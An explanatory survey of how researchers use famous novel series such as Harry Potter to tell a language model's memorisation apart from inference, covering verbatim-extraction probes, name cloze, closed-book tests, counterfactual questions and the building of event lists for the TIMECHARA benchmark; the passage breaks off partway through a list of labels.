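# Fictional universes as test beds for measuring what language models have memorised and what they can infer

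## Why use a famous novel series to test a language model

A large language model is a program trained on an enormous body of text to predict which words come next. Researchers often test how well a model understands what it reads by giving it a story and asking questions about it. But a correct answer doesn't show whether the model worked it out from the story or remembered it from training, where the story may have appeared many times. Famous novel series are useful for studying this problem because a tester can list what happened in them, invent events that did not happen, and ask questions with the model's memory helped, weakened or absent.

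The problem also arises outside fiction. *Identity or Evidence?* (2026) examined a life-science benchmark that asks for predictions about whether clinical programmes advanced. With no evidence in the prompt, the predictions were right in 84.9% of 238 cases. Answers given under an instruction to recall the record, and not to predict, were right in 83.6% of the same cases and matched the predictions 93.7% of the time. The recall task also asked how many programmes the source database listed, and the answers rose with the true numbers (a rank correlation of 0.654). That is hard to explain if the "recalled" answers were only predictions, made without some memory of the database.

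A model can also answer correctly by associating words, without remembering the question or reasoning about it. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a quiz item in which Sammy wants to go where the people are, and the correct option is "populated areas", a phrase closely associated with "people". The paper argues more generally that accuracy on final answers does not show whether a model memorised, associated or reasoned.

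### Recall, inference and kinds of memory

An event in the first of J. K. Rowling's seven *Harry Potter* novels illustrates the distinction. Harry, a new pupil at a school for wizards, receives a flying broomstick, the Nimbus 2000, from Professor McGonagall, who heads his school house. *TIMECHARA* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tests role-playing models, which answer as a given character would at a given moment in the story. The prompts behind the test pair this event with an altered version in which Professor Snape, a teacher who dislikes Harry, gives him the broom. The altered version is the basis for a question: "Why did Professor Snape give Harry a Nimbus 2000?" The correct response is that McGonagall, not Snape, gave it to him.

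Suppose a tester asks a model who gave Harry the broom without showing it any text (a closed-book test). A model that answers "Professor McGonagall" has most likely used *recall*, which means producing an answer already stored during training. Recall draws on the model's *parametric memory*, which is whatever the model retains in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) contrasts parametric memory with contextual knowledge, which the prompt supplies. If the tester pastes the relevant chapter into the prompt, McGonagall's name could come from either the weights or the prompt.

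*Inference* means using the prompt, remembered facts, or both to derive an answer that the model did not store in training. *PersonaEval* (2025) includes an example from the fourth *Harry Potter* book. The model must decide whether an unnamed speaker who mentions "Mr. Weasley" is Harry, Hermione Granger, Ron Weasley or Snape. Hermione is the other speaker, Snape would not talk so casually, and Ron would call his father "Dad", so the answer is Harry. People find this fairly easy, but competent models got it wrong with high confidence, apparently because the name "Weasley" led them to choose Ron.

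A model could also get that question right by remembering the page. Jiang and Ferraro (2026), in *Beyond Math*, describe this shortcut for television scripts, where a model names the speaker by retrieving the script. They borrow two terms from cognitive psychology for what a model might retrieve. *Verbatim memory* retains the exact wording of a text, so a model with it could continue the broomstick scene word for word from the opening sentence. *Gist memory* retains the content without the wording, so a model with only gist memory could report that McGonagall gave Harry a broom but could not reproduce the sentence in which he finds out. Jiang and Ferraro use the terms for styles of recall and do not claim that the network has a separate mechanism for each.

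In the psychological theory behind these terms, the two kinds of memory have opposite effects when a person judges a false statement that resembles a true one. *Evaluating the validity of the simplified conjoint-recognition model* illustrates this with a list of trees. Somebody who remembers reading *pine*, *oak* and *willow* can reject *maple*, but somebody who remembers only "a few trees" tends to accept it. In the broomstick example, a gist as coarse as "a teacher gave Harry a broom" fits Snape as well as McGonagall. Rejecting the Snape version requires remembering who gave the broom, though not necessarily the wording.

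Jiang and Ferraro used instructions to try to separate recall from reasoning. They asked three models to identify the speakers in television dialogue, once with a plain prompt, once with an instruction to retrieve the names directly without reasoning, and once with an instruction to reason from relationships, key events and personality. Compared with the plain prompt, accuracy barely changed with the retrieval instruction and fell by about 10% with the reasoning instruction. Jiang and Ferraro conclude that the models relied on memory by default. This is suggestive, but an instruction is a weak control, because two prompts can produce the same score if the model ignores the difference between them.

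### What a novel series offers

Researchers first chose fiction because the answer to a question about a made-up story is in that story and not in Wikipedia. Richardson, Burges and Renshaw (2013) gave this reason in *MCTest*, for which they paid crowd workers to write 500 short children's stories with 2,000 questions. Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues (2020), in *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension*, still recommended fiction because its contents "cannot be found in corpora". That is true of a newly written story, but it stopped being a safe assumption for published novels in 2023, when *Speak, Memory*, by Chang, Soni and colleagues, found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 could often fill in a character's name missing from a passage, and did so far better for some books than for others. In 2024 Ahn and colleagues made this familiarity a reason for choosing a book. They built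 questions from individual events in *Harry Potter*, *The Lord of the Rings*, *Twilight* and *The Hunger Games*, partly because models at the time stored those series well.

A famous novel series is heavily covered in training data, and it also has a *canon*, the text or texts that settle what is true in the fictional world for a test. The tester has to choose the canon, because the *Harry Potter* films depart from the books and fan fiction departs from both. In *PRELUDE*, Yu, Chung and colleagues (2025) asked people and models whether an invented backstory for a character fits the novel. They told their annotators to judge by the original novel alone and to take characters' statements as true unless the book later exposes them as deceptive. Some cases remained open because readers interpreted a character differently or the author had left something vague. Trained annotators reached a kappa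 of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Factual questions, such as who gave whom a broom, should cause less disagreement than questions about whether a backstory suits a character's personality.

The events of a series also have an order, and its characters learn about them at different times or not at all. Harry receives an Invisibility Cloak at Christmas in his first year. Ron sees this happen and Hermione does not, so they should answer the same question about that morning differently. A question about Harry's wife should baffle him at eleven, though it makes sense to him as an adult. Ahn and colleagues found that GPT-4o, given plain instructions, stayed consistent with the story on 90% of questions about events the character had witnessed, but on only 46% of questions about events still in the character's future. Knowing the plot helps greatly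 with witnessed events, but for future ones the model must also work out what the character cannot know yet and withhold it.

Finally, most of these events can't be inferred from general knowledge of the real world. Nothing about schools or sports equipment implies that McGonagall bought the broom, whereas a quiz item like the one about Sammy can be answered almost entirely from general knowledge. However, a model might still guess that McGonagall gave Harry the broom from her position as head of his house alone. Details that a reader could not predict from the characters' roles therefore make better tests.

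### Why fame helps one measurement and spoils another

A test of memory needs material that was almost certainly in the model's training data. If a model fails a question about an obscure novel, it may have forgotten the book or may never have been trained on it. With *Harry Potter*, a lack of training is an unlikely explanation. Chang and colleagues searched Google for random ten-word strings from the first book and got an average of 3,074 results per string, against 92 for *The Hunger Games*. Many of the copyrighted passages they searched for appeared on review sites and in study guides, which often include chapter-by-chapter summaries as well. A model could therefore remember the gist of a series well without having trained on a complete copy of it.

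The same coverage makes inference harder to measure. Chang and colleagues gave GPT-4 a 250-word passage and asked when the book was first published. Scholars normally treat this task as inference from the language: a mention of an aeroplane suggests the twentieth century, while *thou* and *thee* suggest a much older text. GPT-4's average error was 0.6 years for the 10% of books it had memorised best and 14.5 years for the 10% it had memorised least. An error of 0.6 years is far too small for dating by style, so the model more likely recognised the books and recalled their dates.

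In a second task in the same work, GPT-4 estimated how much time passes within a passage. The answer differs from one passage to the next, so no single fact about the book supplies it. GPT-4's estimates correlated somewhat better with human ones for the best-known tenth of books than for the least-known tenth (0.50 and 0.27), but the difference was not statistically significant, and it almost disappeared between the best-known and least-known fifths (0.47 and 0.46). Familiarity seems to distort scores most when the answer is a fact that somebody has written down about the book. Chang and colleagues warn against expecting a score on *Harry Potter* or *Alice in Wonderland* to carry over to less famous books, and the warning applies to any test that treats such a score as a measure of reading ability.

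### Sorting the questions

A question measures recall or inference depending on whether the model has memorised the answer and whether the answer follows from the prompt. Combining these two conditions gives four kinds of question.

| | Answer derivable from the given material | Answer not derivable from the given material |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer stored** | The prompt contains the scene of the gift. "Who gave Harry the Nimbus 2000?" | The prompt contains no text. "Who gave Harry the Nimbus 2000?" |
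| **Answer not stored** | "Assume that Professor Snape, the head of Slytherin house, gave Harry the Nimbus 2000. Which house does the giver head?" | The prompt contains no text. "What was the name of the shop assistant who sold the Nimbus 2000?" |

When the prompt includes the scene, we can learn little from a correct answer, because reading and remembering both lead to McGonagall. Without the text, the same question tests recall. The Snape question has a *counterfactual premise*, an altered event that the model must assume and reason from. It separates reasoning from recall because the premise leads to Slytherin, while memory of the novel leads to Gryffindor, the house that McGonagall heads. The novels do not name a shop assistant, so the only good answer to that question is that no name is given, and any name the model offers is invented.

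"Derivable" needs a stricter meaning than it has in ordinary speech. *Sufficient Context* (2024) counts a prompt as sufficient if some answer is plausible given the information in it. *Correct Answers from Insufficient Histories* (2026) sets a harder condition. Let $C$ be the text that the model can see and $q$ the question. Let $\mathcal{W}(C)$ be the set of all complete histories that fit both the text and whatever rules the model has been given, and let $f(H', q)$ be the answer to the question in one such history $H'$. The text is sufficient exactly when

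$$\left|\{\, f(H', q) : H' \in \mathcal{W}(C) \,\}\right| = 1,$$

in other words when every history that fits the text gives the same answer. If the prompt says only that a teacher gave Harry a broom, one compatible history has McGonagall as the giver and another has Snape, so the answer is not derivable, even though every reader of the novel knows it. The strict condition suits questions about who, where and in what order. Questions about motive seldom meet it, and for those a tester will probably have to settle for the plausible answer.

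It is hard to establish whether a model has stored a fact, because it may hold the fact and fail to produce it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested this on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. They counted a fact as encoded if a model, given the source text up to that fact, supplied it in more than half of its gradable attempts. They counted it as known only if the model also passed four differently worded questions, two of which reversed the fact. (A model may know that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club and still fail when asked which band played its first gig there.) The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but could not recall 25–33% of them without intermediate reasoning. A wrong answer in a closed-book test is therefore poor evidence that the answer is missing from the model's memory.

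A book's fame also doesn't place every question about it in the top row of the table. *Realize What Matters* (2026) tested whether Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a mid-sized open model, could count and name the victims in *Dracula*. The reference answer lists nine people aboard a ship and four others, whose deaths are scattered through the novel. The model failed both from memory and with the whole novel in the prompt. It may well have memorised most of the individual deaths without memorising the total.

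The table leaves out that possibility because it covers only the material in the prompt. If a model is asked, without any supplied text, whether Harry's broom came from the head of his own house, it can combine two remembered facts, that McGonagall gave it to him and that she heads Gryffindor, and infer an answer it had never stored. Calderon and colleagues call cases that look like this "inference without encoding", but they admit that some may be stored facts that their probes missed. Models can also reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning. They often did so in Yu and colleagues' backstory task, and they trailed people by more than 30% when the reasoning had to be right as well.

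### The order of work

A tester first decides what counts as canon and measures how much of it the model already knows, because the row of the table a question belongs in depends on that knowledge. The tester then lists true events and writes counterfactual ones, mostly by altering true ones, and checks each counterfactual against the canon to make sure it is false. Next, the tester writes questions that the model cannot answer by recall alone. The controls are the same questions with the characters and places renamed, and comparable questions about novels the model has not read or worlds invented for the test. Finally, the tester compares the scores and rules out more ordinary explanations for any gap, such as a renamed passage being harder to read.

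## Measuring how much of a series a model already knows

A tester can ask a model to continue a novel word for word, restore a missing name, identify the book from its opening, say how it ends, or answer questions about the plot. These tests of memory, or *probes*, range from exact wording to general content. A model can pass one probe and fail another on the same book, so the result depends on which one the tester uses.

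### Exact wording

Language models read and write text in *tokens*, each of which is a word or part of a word. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, took passages of 100 tokens from published books. They gave a model the first 50 tokens (the prefix) and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50 (the suffix). If the tokens of a passage $z$ are $z_1, \dots, z_{100}$, the suffix probability is

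$$p_z = \prod_{t=51}^{100} \Pr(z_t \mid z_1, \dots, z_{t-1}).$$

Each factor is the probability the model gives to the correct next token, given all the correct tokens before it. Understanding AI's *Meta's Llama 3.1 can recall 42 percent of the first Harry Potter*, a journalistic account of the work, explains the multiplication with made-up numbers. Suppose a model has read "My favorite sandwich is" and gives the words "peanut", "butter", "and" and "jelly" probabilities of 20%, 90%, 80% and 70% in turn. The probability that it produces the whole phrase is then 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 10%. The tester can calculate this without generating any text, but needs access to the model's token probabilities. Cooper and colleagues therefore used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

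The product shrinks quickly as the suffix gets longer. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 90% will reproduce a 50-token suffix with probability $0.9^{50} \approx 0.005$, or 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues count a suffix as memorised if $p_z$ is at least 0.1%, which is about one attempt in a thousand. Reaching that threshold requires an average probability (a geometric mean) of about 87% per token. Fluency in English alone should not produce probabilities that high across fifty consecutive tokens of a novel the model has never seen.

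One check of the threshold used *Great Big Beautiful Life*, a 2025 novel that Meta's Llama 3.1 models could not have memorised because it was published after their training ended. Apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, none of its suffixes had a probability as high as one in a quadrillion. Another check tested Phi 4, a model whose training did not include whole copyrighted books, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. Phi 4 passed in only four small areas of the book, where Coates quotes widely copied texts such as the King James Bible and a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. A pass is therefore strong evidence that the model has memorised the words, but it doesn't show that the model learned them from that book.

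To map a whole book, Cooper and colleagues moved the 100-token window forward ten characters at a time, which gives roughly 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. They then calculated what share of the book's characters (letters, spaces and punctuation) fall inside at least one suffix that passes:

$$\text{coverage}(\tau) = \frac{1}{L}\,\Bigl|\bigcup_{z:\,p_z \ge \tau} \text{span}(z)\Bigr|,$$

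where $L$ is the length of the book in characters, $\text{span}(z)$ is the set of positions that the suffix of $z$ occupies, and $\tau$ is the chosen threshold. Coverage is generous in one way, since each position counts if any of the windows over it succeeds. It also doesn't measure whether a model can recite the book unaided, because every window starts with 50 tokens of the real text.

Cooper and colleagues applied this test to 200 books and 14 models. They drew half of the books at random from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that several models had been trained on, and chose the other half by hand to include popular and obscure titles. Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books. Even Llama 3.1 70B, one of the models that had memorised the most, passed the test on only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3. The first *Harry Potter* novel was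 a striking exception, as their coverage figures show.

| Model | Book | Coverage at $p_z \ge 1\%$ | at $\ge 10\%$ | at $\ge 50\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter*, book 1 | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter*, book 1 | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |

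At the 0.1% threshold, coverage of *Harry Potter* by Llama 3.1 70B rises to about 96.3%. The 42% in the journalistic account's title comes from an earlier version of the study, which covered 36 books and five models. Mark Lemley, who co-wrote the study, told Understanding AI that if the model had been trained only on quotations from the novel, it should have memorised mainly a few widely quoted passages. Coverage of nearly half the book, even at the strictest threshold, suggests that the full text was well represented in the training data.

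Language models of similar size can memorise very different amounts of the same famous book. Both Llama models in the table are of similar size and trained on Books3, yet coverage of *Harry Potter* at the 50% threshold is almost ten times as high for the newer one. For Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, coverage at the 0.1% threshold is about 49.1% for Llama 3.1 70B, but 3.9% and 5.8% for DeepSeek and Qwen models of about the same size. A tester using a famous series should therefore measure memorisation in the model under test, since a result from another model could be off by a factor of ten.

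Failing this probe is much weaker evidence about memorisation than passing it, because a short prompt can fail to elicit text the model has memorised. Llama 3.1 70B covers about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* with 50-token prefixes and nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. Exact matching also misses passages that a model remembers with small errors. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) gives the example of a passage whose exact suffix had a probability of zero, although versions within five edits of it had a combined probability of 86.3%. A single version, one edit away from the original, accounted for 62.8%.

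A developer can also train a model to prevent word-for-word memory. *Apertus* (2025) describes two open models that were not trained to predict selected tokens in their training data. The developers planted texts from Project Gutenberg, a library of public-domain books, in that data and repeated some of them up to 128 times. The models' continuations still resembled the originals no more than they resembled unrelated Gutenberg texts. A model trained this way could fail every test of exact wording and still know the plots. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports long near-verbatim passages from deployed models, so word-for-word memory is not limited to open ones.

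### Missing names

In 2023 OpenAI did not share token probabilities for ChatGPT and GPT-4, so Chang and colleagues used a test that needs only a one-word answer. In a *name cloze*, the tester removes a character's name from a passage, such as "Ponyboy" from "Stay gold, Ponyboy, stay gold", and asks the model to restore it. They sampled 100 passages from each of 571 works of fiction, each passage 40 to 60 tokens long and containing no other names of people or places. Always answering "Mary", the most frequent name, would have been right 0.6% of the time. One of the researchers tried the task using only the passages and got none right, which suggests that the surrounding words contain very little information about the missing name.

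GPT-4 restored 98% of the names in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, 76% in the first *Harry Potter* book, 51% in *The Fellowship of the Ring* and 48% in *The Hunger Games*. Science fiction and fantasy averaged 23.5%, close to the 24.4% for novels published before 1923, while bestsellers averaged 3.3%. The models tested are now old and their scores are mainly of historical interest, but the method is still in use.

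Scores can differ widely between volumes of the same series. GPT-4 restored 24% of the names in *Casino Royale*, the first James Bond novel, but 11% in *From Russia with Love*. Among Dan Brown's Robert Langdon novels, it restored 26% in *The Da Vinci Code* and 15% in *Inferno*. A high score on the first *Harry Potter* book is therefore weak evidence of how well a model has memorised the sixth, and a tester who draws events from all seven should probe each volume separately.

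A name cloze on a single series can also overstate how much a model has memorised. The 0% human score comes from a mixture of hundreds of books. If every passage comes from *Harry Potter*, a model can guess "Harry" from a wand or an owl and will often be right, even if it has not memorised the passage. The proper baseline for one series is the share of removed names that are the hero's. Katniss Everdeen narrates *The Hunger Games* in the first person, so most of the names in its narration belong to other people, whereas the narrator of *Harry Potter* names Harry on almost every page. This difference in narration may explain some of the gap between 76% and 48%.

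The models' mistakes support this worry about guessing. When ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave a wrong name, they were roughly four times as likely to pick one associated with the best-memorised tenth of books as one associated with the least-memorised tenth. Models evidently tend to give names from famous books when they are unsure, which would raise their scores on those books and lower them on others.

Counting how often a book appears on the web, instead of running the probe, gives at best a rough guide to how well a model knows a modern series. Chang and colleagues compared each book's name-cloze score with the number of Google results for short strings from it. The rank correlation was 0.74 for books published before 1928, most of which are freely available online, but only 0.37 for later ones. They suspect that popularity raises both numbers, because a widely read book is copied, quoted and discussed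 more.

The name-cloze score predicts where memory will distort another task. ChatGPT, like GPT-4, dated passages far more accurately when they came from books it knew well. Its average error was 3.3 years for the best-known tenth of books and 29.8 years for the least-known tenth. It also declined to give a date for 4% of the best-known books and 9% of the least-known. Although a correct name doesn't show that the model remembers the scene's events, a high score for a whole book is a good sign that the model may bring outside knowledge to questions about it.

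### Five probes on one story

Some tests need stories that a model does *not* know. *ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) stopped 40 stories partway through, had six current models play the characters from that point, and compared the results with what the author had written. A model that remembered the real ending would have spoiled the comparison, so every story first had to pass five probes on each of the six models.

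| Probe | What the model receives | What it has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | The opening 300 words | The identity of the work |
| Name cloze | A 50-word passage with one character's name removed | The name |
| Continuation | A 60-word prefix | The exact words that follow |
| Ending | The title and a synopsis of the setup | How the story ends |
| Title | The title, author and place of publication | Whether it knows the story |

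Continuations were scored by how many four-word sequences they reproduced from the original story and by the longest stretch that matched it. A story stayed in the collection only if no probe found evidence that any model knew its text.

The continuation probe tests verbatim memory, while the ending probe tests memory of the gist, since a model can state an ending correctly in its own words. The recognition probe tests whether a model can match a text to its title. A model could pass by recognising a much-quoted first page while knowing little of what follows, and a model that knows the plot from summaries could fail because it has never seen the page. Testers can also use this probe after renaming the characters, to check whether the model can still identify the book. The title probe seems the weakest of the five, because a model may have seen a book's title only in a catalogue, or may claim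 to know a book that it doesn't.

Zhang and colleagues reviewed every apparent sign of memorisation by hand and concluded that all of them were false alarms. Some of the removed names were easy to guess, and the researchers replaced one story because any model could supply its missing names. The drama scripts repeat a heading at the start of each scene, so a model could continue the heading without having seen the script before. A few odd results came from the service that ran the model and disappeared on a clean rerun. Some models also predicted an ending correctly because the story followed the conventions of its genre, and the researchers kept scripts with such endings.

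Their conclusion is plausible partly because the models had little or no chance to train on the stories, twenty of which appeared in magazines in 2026 and twenty of which were unpublished scripts. A tester can't rule out training on *Harry Potter* in this way, and would mistake the same false alarms for memory. A model that has never seen the last book could still predict that the hero defeats the villain. A better question about the ending would be one that genre conventions don't answer, such as which of two minor characters survives. Running the same probes on a recent, unfamiliar novel in the same genre, as Cooper and colleagues did when testing for exact wording, would also help show how often a model passes without memory.

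### Questions without the story

The most general probe is a closed-book test with ordinary questions. Bamman, Chang and colleagues (2026) used one in *Evaluating Multimodal Narrative Understanding of Popular Hollywood Films* to find out how much of their own benchmark models could answer from memory. Seven of the researchers had watched 61 popular films made between 1929 and 1963 and written 779 four-option questions about them. The team then gave three models only the title and year of each film and asked the questions. Gemini Pro 3.1 got 39.4% right, Claude Opus 4.7 40.7% and GPT 5.5 38.8%.

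Guessing alone would give 25%, so a tester has to correct for that before treating a score as a measure of knowledge. Still, the models clearly beat chance without seeing a frame. An earlier film test had a similar problem. Bamman and colleagues cite a score of 66.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro from titles and dates alone, against 50% for guessing.

A model can score above chance on a closed-book test without remembering the story. The wording of a question can give away its answer, and so can implausible wrong options. Bamman and colleagues tried to avoid obviously irrelevant options for this reason. A correct answer to "Which character is shown smoking?" might come from memory of the film, general knowledge of the actor or luck, and the score doesn't distinguish between them.

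To reduce the effect of memory, the questions were ranked by how many of the three models had answered them correctly. They were then added to the final benchmark, starting with those that no model got right, until the models' average score reached about 25%. This kept 628 questions and dropped 151.

The three models averaged 39.6% on the original 779 questions, or about 309 correct answers. An average of 25% on the 628 remaining questions is 157 correct answers. The difference of 152 is almost exactly the number of questions dropped, so all three models must have answered practically every dropped question correctly. The filter therefore removed hardly any questions that only one or two of the models knew. The models can average 25% on the remaining questions and still remember some of the answers, as long as they do worse than chance on the others.

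The filter tends to remove questions whose obvious option is correct, because all three models usually choose it. The remaining questions are therefore more likely to have an obvious option that is wrong. When Bamman and colleagues gave these questions to five other models without the films, the scores ran from 20.4% to 26.6%. The two lowest, 20.4% and 21.5%, came from small open models and are further below 25% than sampling error easily explains. A surplus of misleading questions could explain this, but so could the small models' failure to give answers in a usable form.

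The filter also changes the balance of subjects. It removed 38.9% of the questions about representation, such as whether a film passes the Bechdel test (two named women talk to each other about something other than a man), but only 13.0% of those about setting. According to Bamman and colleagues, this is because viewers often discuss representation and symbolism online but seldom record which rooms appear on screen. The filtered benchmark therefore puts more weight on visual detail. A lower score on it could mean that the model can no longer rely on memory, or just that the remaining questions are harder.

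This complicates comparisons with people. Human viewers scored 82.0% on 133 questions about ten of the films, and the best model scored 61.1% on the filtered set with full video and sound. The human test had 13.3 questions per film, compared with an average of 12.8 in the full pool and 10.3 in the filtered set, so it probably included questions that the filter later removed. If those questions were easier for people too, the real gap is smaller than 21 points.

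Some influence of memory also seems to survive the filter. Gemini 3 Flash tended to score higher with the video on films where it also scored higher without it (a rank correlation of 0.43 across the 61 films). Claude Haiku 4.5 read Gemini's descriptions of the films instead of watching them, and its scores also correlated with Gemini's scores without the video, at 0.37. Bamman and colleagues infer that Gemini's knowledge of the films had leaked into its descriptions. The correlations could also arise because some films had easier questions, which would help every model with or without the video. The models did slightly worse on films with more search results, which counts against a simple explanation based on memorisation.

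For a series as famous as *Harry Potter*, removing every question that a model can answer without the text would probably discard most of the useful questions and leave obscure or misleading ones. A tester who wants to compare recall with inference can instead keep every question and record whether each model answers it correctly without the text.

### Why wording and events come apart

A model can learn the events of a novel without memorising its wording. Study guides, reviews and fan discussions all mention that McGonagall gave Harry a broom, but in different words, so training on them repeats the event without repeating any one sentence. Word-for-word memory depends heavily on repeated exposure to the same string, which is why models reproduce famous quotations even from books they haven't trained on. A training method like the one used for Apertus further widens the gap between knowledge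 of events and recall of wording. The company that runs a closed model can also filter its output, so the model may fail to produce a text it has memorised.

A model can also reproduce a passage but fail to answer a question about it. A test of exact wording gives the model 50 tokens of the original, which are a very strong cue, while a question like "Who gave Harry the Nimbus 2000?" contains almost none of the scene's wording. Calderon and colleagues found the same gap with facts from Wikipedia, many of which models could supply when continuing the source text but not when asked directly.

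A novel often doesn't state an event the way a tester would list it. Harry learns about the broom from a note, signed by McGonagall, that comes with the parcel. A model could continue the note word for word and still have to infer from the signature who sent the broom. The 96.3% coverage for Llama 3.1 70B therefore doesn't mean that the model can answer questions about 96.3% of the events in the book. Many 50-token passages contain no event, and many events take several pages.

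The most direct way to find out whether a model knows a particular event is to ask it a closed-book question about that event, preferably in several wordings, because a single failure may be a failure of retrieval. The tester also has to question each model separately. Across films, closed-book scores on the filtered film questions had a rank correlation of only 0.11 between Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, and 0.44 between GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The filter had already removed the questions that three larger models all knew, which would weaken any agreement, and each film had only about ten questions left, but even so, one model's record of known and unknown events is a poor substitute for another's.

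## Turning the novels into a list of true events

Testers need a list of events before they can ask about particular ones. Ahn and colleagues made such a list for *TIMECHARA*, and their procedure is a useful example because they published their prompts, their counts and many of the errors they found. The list contains 1,643 *event summaries*, which are one-sentence statements of something that happens in a scene. Of these, 914 come from *Harry Potter*, 261 from *The Lord of the Rings*, 245 from *Twilight* and 223 from *The Hunger Games*. Ahn and colleagues used the summaries to produce 10,895 test items about what 14 characters should know at different points in their stories.

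### Choosing the texts

Ahn's team needed famous books whose full text and character descriptions were easy to obtain. They took the events from the novels and the personality descriptions from Fandom, a website where fans write encyclopedias (wikis) about fictional worlds.

A fan wiki is safer as an index for finding the right chapter than as the source of the events. Copying events from it would be quicker, because fans have already summarised and ordered them, but its editors can draw on films, games and interviews as well as the books, and they write about whatever interests them. Models have probably trained on the same pages, so a copied list would also favour events that a model has already seen in summary.

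The films differ from the books in ways that are easy to miss. In the first *Harry Potter* film, Harry unwraps his broom at the breakfast table. In the book, McGonagall warns him in a note not to open the parcel there, and he and Ron take it away. "Harry unwrapped the broom at breakfast" is therefore true only of the film.

Later statements by the author are harder to classify. In 2007, when the series was complete, Rowling said that she had always thought of Dumbledore, the headmaster of Harry's school, as gay. The philosopher Tamar Szabó Gendler, quoted in The Dish's *A Philosophical Reading Of Harry Potter* (2011), points out that Rowling never says this in the roughly 4,100 pages of the novels, so it could at most be a "secondary" truth that follows from something else. Some critics, she explains in The Philosophers' Magazine's *Is Dumbledore Gay?*, hold that an author can't decide what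 the words mean, so readers should judge by the text alone. "Intentionalists" such as E. D. Hirsch Jr. hold instead that the author's intention fixes the correct interpretation.

A tester has to name the texts that count as canon, but doesn't have to settle this dispute. A broad definition, in The Conversation's *Who owns Dumbledore*, includes all of Rowling's writings and commentary. The seven novels alone are easier to work with, because anyone who owns them can check a claim against the text. Under that narrower definition, Dumbledore's sexuality is an open question, even if most models answer it confidently. They could have learned the answer from news reports or fan fiction. The Conversation's *How JK Rowling uses the social web* describes how fan fiction had explored the subject before Rowling's statement.

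### From a scene to one sentence

Ahn and colleagues reused 1,037 *Harry Potter* scenes that other researchers had selected by hand. They used GPT-4 Turbo to extract 300 scenes from each of the other series. The sample prompt supplies part of a chapter and asks for five scenes, each 15 to 35 sentences long with at least five pieces of dialogue. Each scene must also be about a specific event, item or person and be unique in the series.

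GPT-4 then wrote one past-tense sentence about the most distinctive moment in each scene and listed the people physically present. For the broomstick scene, the summary used in the prompts is "Harry received a Nimbus 2000, a gift from Professor McGonagall."

That sentence has about the right amount of detail. "Harry received a broom" would be too vague, because he receives another, the Firebolt, in the third book. A longer sentence could add the breakfast table, the note and the six owls that carried the parcel, but a mistake in any of these would make the whole sentence false, and it would be harder to tell which detail a model had failed to remember.

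Summarising each scene in one sentence leaves out most of what happens. In *Staying in Character*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) split eight novels into 360 scenes and extracted 12,468 separate facts, about 35 per scene. Each fact has a subject, a relation and an object, plus a cause if the text gives one. A list like this is better than whole-event summaries for testing small details, but worse for questions about the plot.

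Requiring events to be unique favours major events over minor ones, and requiring dialogue excludes many scenes in which a character is alone. This probably makes the list easier for a model to recall, since fans discuss distinctive scenes most. A tester who wants to compare recall with inference should add some minor events and label them. The tester could count an event as major if later events depend on it. Harry receiving the broom is then major, because he plays in matches on it, while the number of owls is minor.

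A model can write the summaries quickly, but if it learned about the series in training, it may add details from memory that aren't in the scene. In an example from one of the prompts that Ahn's team used for writing questions, the summary describes how Ron's broken wand erased the memory of a teacher, Gilderoy Lockhart, and the sample answer adds that this happened in "their second year at Hogwarts". The addition is correct, but nothing in the summary supports it, and a model could add a false detail in the same way.

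Human readers are slower than models, and two readers may choose different moments from the same scene. Tang and colleagues had a model draft each of their test questions from a scene. The researchers, who had read all eight novels in full, then checked each question against its scene and discarded borderline cases. Combining a model with human readers in this way seems a reasonable compromise for a list of events too.

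### Who was there, and when

It can be hard to decide whom to list as present. Harry and Ron are at breakfast when the broom arrives, but McGonagall takes part only through her note. Hermione confronts the boys on the stairs about the parcel a few minutes later, so she counts as present only if the tester includes that moment in the scene.

A model can also list a character as present when the scene only mentions them. In the sample scene in Ahn and colleagues' prompt, Harry's aunt says that a neighbour, Mrs. Figg, has broken her leg and can't look after him, but the sample list of participants includes Mrs. Figg. Tang and colleagues reduce this risk by recording whether each main character is present and active, present but silent, or only mentioned.

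Ahn's team then placed each event in the timeline by recording its book and chapter, and did the same for moments in the characters' lives. Harry, Ron and Hermione share 25 such moments: 1 September, Christmas and the end of the story in all seven books, and Halloween in four of them. The other series have no such recurring dates, so the team chose moments for each character separately. For Frodo, they included Bilbo's farewell party. This gave 219 time points in total, each of which is one character at one moment.

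Chapter numbers are too coarse to order some events. In the first book, Harry's broom arrives weeks before Halloween, but both events are in chapter 10 and would be 1-10 in Ahn's notation. Numbering the scenes within each chapter would fix this. Flashbacks need a second number to record when the events happened, because readers learn of them out of order. In the second book, for example, Harry sees a memory from fifty years earlier. The tester needs the date of the memory to put the events in order, and the chapter to work out when Harry learned of them.

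### Four labels from one event

Once an event has a list of participants and a place in the timeline, the tester can work out what a given character should say about it. Ahn and colleagues use four labels:

- *Future*: the event has not happened yet, so the character should show no knowledge of it.
- *Past-presence*: the event has happened and the character was there, so the character should not deny having been there.
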